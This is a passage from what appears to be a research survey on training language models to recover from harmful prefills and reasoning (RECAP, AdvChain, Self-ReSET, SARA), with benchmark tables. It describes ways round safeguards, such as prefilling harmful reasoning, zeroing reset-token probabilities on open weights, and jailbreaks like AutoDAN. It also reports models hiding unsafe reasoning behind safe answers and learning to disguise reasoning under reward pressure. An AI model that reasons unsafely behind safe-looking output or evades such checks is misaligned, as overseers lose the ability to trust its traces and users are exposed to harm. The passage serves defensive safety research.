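Later fine-tuning can remove a model's ability to recover much faster than its ability to refuse from the first word. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9b-it on the harmless instructions in Alpaca. After 50 steps, its refusal rate with 100-token prefills had fallen from 90% to 10%. When they fine-tuned the original chat model for 1,000 steps, the header probe still flagged more than 99% of those prefills. The probe was less reliable against jailbreak prompts. One kind, AutoDAN, got past it 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 44% of the time after the 1,000 steps.

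Sel, Li and colleagues found a related weakness in the fine-tuning objective that Qi and colleagues used to protect the first few tokens. When they used this objective to fine-tune a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples, the model kept its ordinary refusals but largely lost its ability to recover from a harmful prefill. It answered 5.3% of HEx-PHI requests harmfully without a prefill and 80.3% with one.

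The alternative protects the positions that matter for backtracking. It uses the original BSAFE model to compute the probability of backtracking at each token of the new data. Where that probability exceeds 1%, the new model is trained to match the original's probabilities for the backtracking tokens instead of learning the new text. The success rate after a prefill was then 7.7%.

### Text the user has already seen

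Most chat services stream a reply as the model writes it, so the user may read or save a passage before a reset deletes it. A reset can come at any point before the reply ends, so the software must either hold back the whole reply or risk showing text that it later deletes. The one-second delay that Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured therefore understates the problem for resets.

If the system checks every 100 tokens and streams text without delay, up to 100 harmful tokens can reach the user before the next check. The jailbreak prompt tests don't penalise this, because they count an attack as failed if any check flags the response, however late.

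A buffer reduces the leak but adds some delay. In *CARE* (2025), the software streams text that a guard model has approved and holds back the latest tokens. If the guard model detects harm, the software clears the buffer and the model tries again from the approved text. Sampling again has limited effect, and it seems especially likely to fail after a harmful prefill, because the new attempt continues from the same opening. *SentGuard* (2026) checks complete sentences while the model writes the next ones, and releases only those that pass. RLBF also needs a buffer, which must be at least as long as the passage the model deletes, or part of the passage will already be on the screen.

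Earlier checks have less context to work with. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common errors of streaming classifiers, blocking sensitive but harmless text and missing some jailbreaks, to their lack of later tokens. The classifier in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can stop a response before the harmful part appears. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) nevertheless reports that checks at a random 20% of generation steps worked substantially better than one check after the response was complete.

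### Who controls the decoding

A hosted service runs the software that picks tokens, deletes text and performs the checks, so its users can't skip these steps. The provider still has to protect the special tokens. The tests of resets and BSAFE assume that an attacker can't place these tokens in a prompt or change their probabilities. Some services let customers adjust the logits of individual tokens, and a provider using resets would have to exclude the reset token from that setting.

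On an open-weight model, the user can set the probability of a reset or backtrack token to zero. When Sel and colleagues blocked these tokens in an RLBF model, its rate of harmful answers to requests without inserted text rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the ordinary chat model's 24%. The user can also let the model reset but keep the text that the generation software was supposed to delete. Any-Depth Alignment is even easier to avoid because it exists only in the software. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for systems whose operator controls generation.

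A company that builds a product on someone else's hosted model can run an external classifier on the output, but it usually can't read hidden states, which the header probe requires. The lookahead worked on Claude Sonnet 4 because that model accepted a final assistant message. The newest Claude models reject such messages, so only Anthropic could run the same check on them.

A provider that can enforce these checks can usually also refuse prefills altogether. On a hosted service, the checks are therefore mainly useful against disguised requests that lead the model to write harmful text itself. People who run open weights can prefill freely and leave the checks out, so any protection in that case has to come from what the model has learned to do in ordinary text.

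## Teaching reasoning models to overturn harmful reasoning

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer, so if the trace opens harmfully, the model can reconsider in the rest of the trace and then write a harmless answer. When the harmful opening is in the answer itself, the model can only break off, and the user still sees the opening. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also gives reasoning models practice at rechecking earlier steps, which might carry over to harmful requests.

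A model's reasoning trace is part of its own turn, so anyone who can prefill the response can write the start of the trace, or all of it, and the answer then builds on that text. Models also do little further reasoning after a harmful prefill. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, found that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote about 200 more tokens of reasoning, compared with more than 6,000 on competition mathematics problems.

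A short reminder can be enough to make a model reconsider harmful reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes software that monitors the reasoning trace and inserts a reminder to think safely when a safety score falls too low. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate for a model that reasons about images and text fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. The user of an open-weight model can leave out such software, so several groups have tried to train models to reconsider without a reminder.

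### How far borrowed reasoning steers the answer

Peng and colleagues began with a diagnostic experiment in which they gave six reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was safe. They then repeated the test with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning inserted at the start of each trace. The inserted reasoning came from the least safe and the safest of five models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The names of these five models begin with DS. The table gives the share of safe answers and the relative change from each model's score without inserted reasoning.

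| Model | No prefill | Opening from DSQwen-1.5B | Opening from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% (own reasoning) | 51.1% (+265%) |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% (−42%) | 63.6% (+77%) |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% (−22%) | 71.2% (+23%) |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% (−30%) | 69.3% (+2%) |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% (−51%) | 74.4% (own reasoning) |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% (−19%) | 84.4% (−11%) |

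The paper reports that the weaker model's reasoning cut safety scores by 36.4% on average and that the safer model's reasoning raised them by 91.7%. Both figures are means of the relative changes in the other four DS models. The two effects are about the same size in percentage points, with an average fall of 21 and an average rise of 20. The 91.7% figure is so large mainly because DSQwen-1.5B started at only 14% and more than tripled its score. Without that model, the mean relative rise is 34%.

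Prefilling a model with its own reasoning hardly changed its score, so the content of the borrowed reasoning must matter, not just the interruption. Qwen3-4B, from a different family, became less safe even with the "safer" donor, which itself scored well below Qwen3-4B. The models seem to move towards the donor's level of safety, whether it is higher or lower than their own. Similarly, in mathematics, a weak model's opening lowered the accuracy of stronger models, and a strong model's opening raised the accuracy of weaker ones.

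### RECAP's training loop

Peng and colleagues first released their training method, RECAP, in 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026. The name stands for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling, where "counter-aligned" means that the prefilled reasoning points away from the right answer. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Training then works as follows:

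1. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the software prefills the trace with up to 500 words of misleading reasoning. Harmful requests get unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model. Harmless requests get overcautious reasoning from a copy of that model that the researchers had fine-tuned to refuse too much.
2. The model continues from the prefill 16 times, each time finishing the trace and writing a final answer.
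3. A separate model scores each final answer, for safety if the request was harmful and for helpfulness if it was harmless. It doesn't score the trace.
4. The update makes the tokens in high-scoring continuations more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. It covers only tokens that the model wrote after the prefill.

The update weights each continuation i by its advantage, which compares its reward R(i) with those of the rest of the group:

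A(i) = ( R(i) − mean of R ) / standard deviation of R

Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations turn back to a safe answer and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the four have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all 16 had failed, their rewards would be equal, and the software would discard the prompt. The model therefore has to recover at least occasionally before this training can teach it to recover more often.

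Prefilling addresses the exploration problem because the model practises recovering from harmful openings even if it would rarely write them itself. Rewarding the final answer also avoids Young's harm horizon, the point beyond which turning back no longer changes the reward, because a safe answer earns the full reward however harmful the reasoning trace has become. The main objection later raised to the method concerned this feature of the reward.

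The harmless half of the prefills is meant to prevent over-refusal. If every misleading trace led towards harm, a model could earn full reward by always rejecting its earlier reasoning and refusing. That rule fails on overcautious traces. When the request is how to stop a Python process and the trace ends in a refusal, the model earns the reward only by overturning the refusal and helping. The model therefore has to reconsider the request whether the trace leads towards harm or towards refusal.

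This reasoning is plausible, but the published experiments don't isolate the effect of the overcautious prefills. In the ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, the researchers prefilled only the harmful requests. The model still gave helpful answers to 92.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest when half of the harmful training requests had prefills, compared with 90.4% when none did. It may have stayed helpful mainly because its training included harmless requests and rewarded it for answering them.

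### Gains over ordinary reinforcement learning

The relevant baseline is the same reinforcement learning on the same prompts without prefills. The first four rows of the table show the share of safe answers, the next two show the share of helpful answers to harmless requests, and the last shows accuracy. The prefills in the second row came from DSQwen-1.5B, which supplied none of the training prefills. FORTRESS and WildJailbreak are both sets of jailbreak prompts, each with a harmless counterpart.

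| Test | 8B, before training | 8B, ordinary RL | 8B, RECAP | 14B, before training | 14B, ordinary RL | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| StrongREJECT with harmful prefill | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| FORTRESS | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 57.9% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
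| XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| MATH500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning removed more than half of the unsafe answers after a harmful prefill, and RECAP removed most of the rest. The models were weakly aligned at first, so they probably wrote enough harmful reasoning during ordinary training to get some practice at turning back. The paper's summary figures are again relative. Its 21.0% gain on jailbreak prompts, for example, averages 15 percentage points. The reduction in over-refusal comes almost entirely from the 8B model, because the 14B model refused few harmless requests after either kind of training.

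The jailbreak tests had no prefill, so training the model to overturn inserted reasoning seems to have helped even when a disguised request led it to reason badly by itself. The training also helped against attacks that hide the request in a programming task. The 8B model gave safe answers to 79% to 85% of these requests, compared with 52% to 63% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Three human raters labeled 250 responses and found about the same gap between the two methods as GPT-4o did.

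The reset tokens of Zhang, Chi and colleagues did much worse in this comparison. When Peng and colleagues trained the 8B model to use them, it gave safe answers after 67.5% of harmful prefills, less often than when it was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

All of these figures come from one answer per request, so an attacker who can retry would probably succeed on more requests.

### How much to prefill

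Peng and colleagues varied the prefill length and the share of harmful requests that had a prefill, using the 8B model and no mathematics problems.

| Setting | Safe after harmful prefill | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefills | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% of harmful requests | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
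| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |
| 100 words | 93.0% | 73.9% | 92.4% |
| 300 words | 96.8% | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| 500 words | 98.4% | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| 700 words | 97.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% |

Adding prefills to a quarter of the harmful requests was enough to teach the model to recover from most harmful prefills, but it took a larger share to help against jailbreak prompts. When every harmful request had a prefill, the model no longer practised starting its own reasoning on such requests, which may be why its jailbreak score fell. The researchers chose 50% and 500 words as a compromise between safety and helpfulness. Small differences in the table mean little, since the no-prefill baseline scored anywhere from 79% to 88% after a harmful opening across the paper's experiments, which used somewhat different training data.

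Whether the prefilled reasoning was safe or harmful mattered more than either setting. A model trained with prefills of safe reasoning gave safe answers after only 57.8% of harmful prefills, compared with 82.4% for a model trained without prefills. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it, so it learns little about correcting harmful reasoning or starting safe reasoning on its own.

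### Self-reflection and repeated overriding

RECAP made models question their own reasoning more often. On WildJailbreak, with no inserted text, 74.2% of reasoning traces contained such self-reflection, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-reflection therefore doesn't depend on noticing an inserted passage, much as models in the preference experiments could resist inserted text without detecting it.

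Recovery often came late. After a harmful prefill, the first sign of self-reflection appeared in the first quarter of the new reasoning for 31.1% of requests, in the middle half for 56.9%, and in the last quarter for 12.0%. If these traces were about 200 tokens long, as the 14B model's were on average, a search of only the first 50 tokens after the prefill would have missed about two thirds of the reversals.

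The researchers also tested whether recovery lasts when someone overrides the model's reasoning again after it has corrected itself. Over three rounds, the number of unsafe answers from the RECAP model rose from 4 to 8 out of 313. The number from the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rose from 65 to 95.

In a harsher test, a harmful trace replaced all of the model's reasoning, so it had to answer at once. The RECAP models still gave safe answers to 98.1% (8B) and 96.5% (14B) of requests, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-reflection can't explain this result, because the model wrote none of the trace. It must also have learned to refuse at the start of the answer despite harmful reasoning. This protects someone who reads only the answer well, but it makes a safe answer poor evidence of safe reasoning.

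### Supervised examples of corrected reasoning

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used supervised fine-tuning and extended recovery examples from answers to reasoning traces. They argue that safety training on flawless traces leaves a model unable to stop a small error from growing, which they call the snowball effect. In traces that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, the average harm rating rose from below 1.5 to above 4 on a five-point scale.

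Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers selected traces that started safe and ended harmful. The gradual slope also doesn't establish that individual traces turned harmful gradually, because the average would climb smoothly even if each trace turned suddenly at a different point.

A stronger model made their 1,000 training examples by rewriting existing traces. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts with a safe analysis of a harmful request, drifts towards helping, then identifies the danger and returns to refusal. In the other 200, the reasoning starts with a helpful analysis of a harmless request, begins to justify refusing, then corrects the mistake. When the researchers changed the mix, more harmful-request examples made attacks less successful, and more harmless-request examples reduced over-refusal.

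To test recovery, Zhu and colleagues prefilled 150 traces that started safely and then turned towards compliance. With one response per request, AdvChain training reduced the attack success rate from 74.7% to 9.3% for DeepSeek-R1-7B and from 30.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3-4B. Training on an equal number of flawless traces from the STAR-1 dataset reduced the rates only to 54.7% and 12.7%. For the DeepSeek model, AdvChain raised over-refusal on XSTest from 16.8% to 18.0%, whereas STAR-1 raised it to 42.0%. However, the test traces were structured much like AdvChain's training examples, and a different kind of harmful reasoning might succeed more often.

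Unlike RECAP and the earlier recovery examples, AdvChain applies its loss to the whole trace, including the harmful drift, so the model learns to write the drift as well as the correction. This could expose anyone who can read the trace to harmful text that the model would not otherwise have written. The published attack success rates don't measure this, because they depend only on the final answer.

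In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that both methods teach models to recover from mistakes they didn't make themselves. They train the model on its own mistakes instead. During reinforcement learning, a guard model checks each reasoning trace and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The software cuts the trace there and stores it. Later, the model continues from the stored trace and is rewarded if its final answer is safe. New failures replace old ones, so the training examples stay current as the model changes. The researchers report better recovery than with the methods they compared, including RECAP, especially against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

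RECAP's results partly counter the objection, since a Qwen model trained on reasoning from a small Llama model did as well as one trained on reasoning from a Qwen-based model. Learning only from the model's own failures also brings back a form of the exploration problem. As failures become rare, the training runs out of stored examples and falls back on ordinary prompts.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

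A reward on the final answer gives a model no direct reason to stop reasoning harmfully, as long as it refuses at the end. *HarmThoughts* (2026) warns that training on outputs alone can hide unsafe reasoning behind safe-looking responses. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses "leak" for unsafe reasoning followed by a safe-looking answer, and "escape" for harmless-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer. A leak is a form of delayed refusal, so it still counts as recovery.

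*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning trace and answer disagree on safety. It counts a trace as safe if a guard model finds it harmless overall, or if in at least one sentence the model recognises the request as harmful and refuses, stops or changes course for that reason. On StrongREJECT, a harmful prefill raised the rate of disagreement from 2.6% to 33.2% for DS-Qwen3-8B and from 5.8% to 37.4% for Gemma4-8B. The rate hardly changed for DS-Qwen2-14B (26.2% to 25.6%), but this isn't reassuring, because the measure doesn't count cases where the trace and the answer are both harmful.

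The paper calls this deceptive alignment, but a mismatch between trace and answer doesn't show intent to deceive. The researchers attribute the mismatch to rewards based on the final answer. Their evidence is that the models' hidden states separate harmful from harmless requests much more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. But this difference can't explain the mismatch by itself, because gpt-oss-20b shows it too, and its traces and answers disagreed on only 1.6% of prefilled requests.

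Their training method, SARA, keeps RECAP's prefills and adds a reward for the trace. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × R(trace) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × R(answer)

where R(trace) and R(answer) are safety scores between 0 and 1, N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and turns away from it. If no sentence does so, k equals N and the first term is zero. Suppose a 20-sentence trace turns back after five sentences, with a trace score of 0.8 and a perfectly safe answer. The reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.8. A trace that never turns back can still earn 0.5 from a safe answer, so the incentive to reason safely is real but limited.

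The table shows results after harmful prefills on StrongREJECT. Zhou and colleagues trained the RECAP versions themselves on the same 2,000 prompts as SARA.

| Model | Training | Trace recognises harm and turns back | Safe answer | Trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen3-8B | None added | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
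| DS-Qwen2-14B | None added | 32.9% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 84.7% |

The RECAP results support the objection, particularly for the 8B model, where nearly every answer was safe but more than 40% of the reasoning traces never turned back. SARA improved the reasoning but produced about four times as many unsafe answers as RECAP, though they remained rare (2.6% compared with 0.6% for the 8B model, and 4.2% compared with 1.0% for the 14B model). Which method is better depends on who can read the trace. RECAP is probably better for a hosted service that hides the trace, but for an open-weight model the harmful reasoning matters as much as the answer.

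When training rewarded only the safety of the reasoning trace, the 8B model still gave safe answers after harmful prefills 99.4% of the time, as it did with RECAP. The trace and answer agreed in 84.4% of cases. Safe reasoning apparently tends to lead to a safe answer.

The same experiments raise doubts about how much RECAP's prefills contribute. When Zhou and colleagues removed the prefills from RECAP training, the 14B model's safe answers after harmful prefills fell from 99.0% to 92.7%, but the 8B model's rose slightly, from 99.4% to 99.8%. On requests with no prefill, both models recognised harm in their reasoning more often when they had been trained without prefills. These results conflict with the broad gains that Peng and colleagues report, though Zhou and colleagues used fewer prompts, four continuations per prompt instead of 16, and a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small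 set of added parameters. Neither method did well against an attack in which the user's message imitates the model's safety reasoning, with only 50% to 56% of answers being safe.

A reward on the trace also depends on a judge that can assess reasoning. In *TRACE* (2026), 14 of 18 guard models were best at judging requests, second best at final answers and worst at traces. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) adds that a single score for a whole trace can miss a short unsafe passage. SARA partly addresses this by checking the trace sentence by sentence. Its judge agreed with human raters on 93 of 100 traces, and SARA also outperformed RECAP by 15 to 18 points on the 8B model when scored by two judges not used in training.

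The reward rises when a sentence rejecting the request appears early, so a model could learn to write that sentence without letting it guide the rest of its reasoning. Judges can't rule this out. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models under such pressure learned to disguise their reasoning, which would make the trace less useful for detecting harm.

### Whether larger models recover better

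None of these groups trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. RECAP's models had 4, 8 and 14 billion, SARA's 8 and 14 billion, Self-ReSET's 7 and 8 billion, and AdvChain's between 0.6 and 7 billion. One reason is the hardware required. Training with RECAP took 32 high-end graphics processors for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model.

Size alone doesn't seem to help models recover. In the diagnostic experiment, borrowed reasoning reduced the 32B model's safety more than that of any smaller model. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models recovered no better than smaller ones, and often worse, from short, irrelevant thoughts inserted into their traces. The same trend appeared when the inserted thought contained a harmful request.

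Some larger models resist harmful reasoning, including gpt-oss-120b and, within the limits described earlier, Qwen3-Next Thinking. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b recognised the harm and turned back in 97.8% of its prefilled traces without any of the training described here, so how OpenAI trained these models probably matters more than model size. It is unknown whether RECAP or SARA would improve a model that already recovers this often, because both groups started from models with weak safety training.
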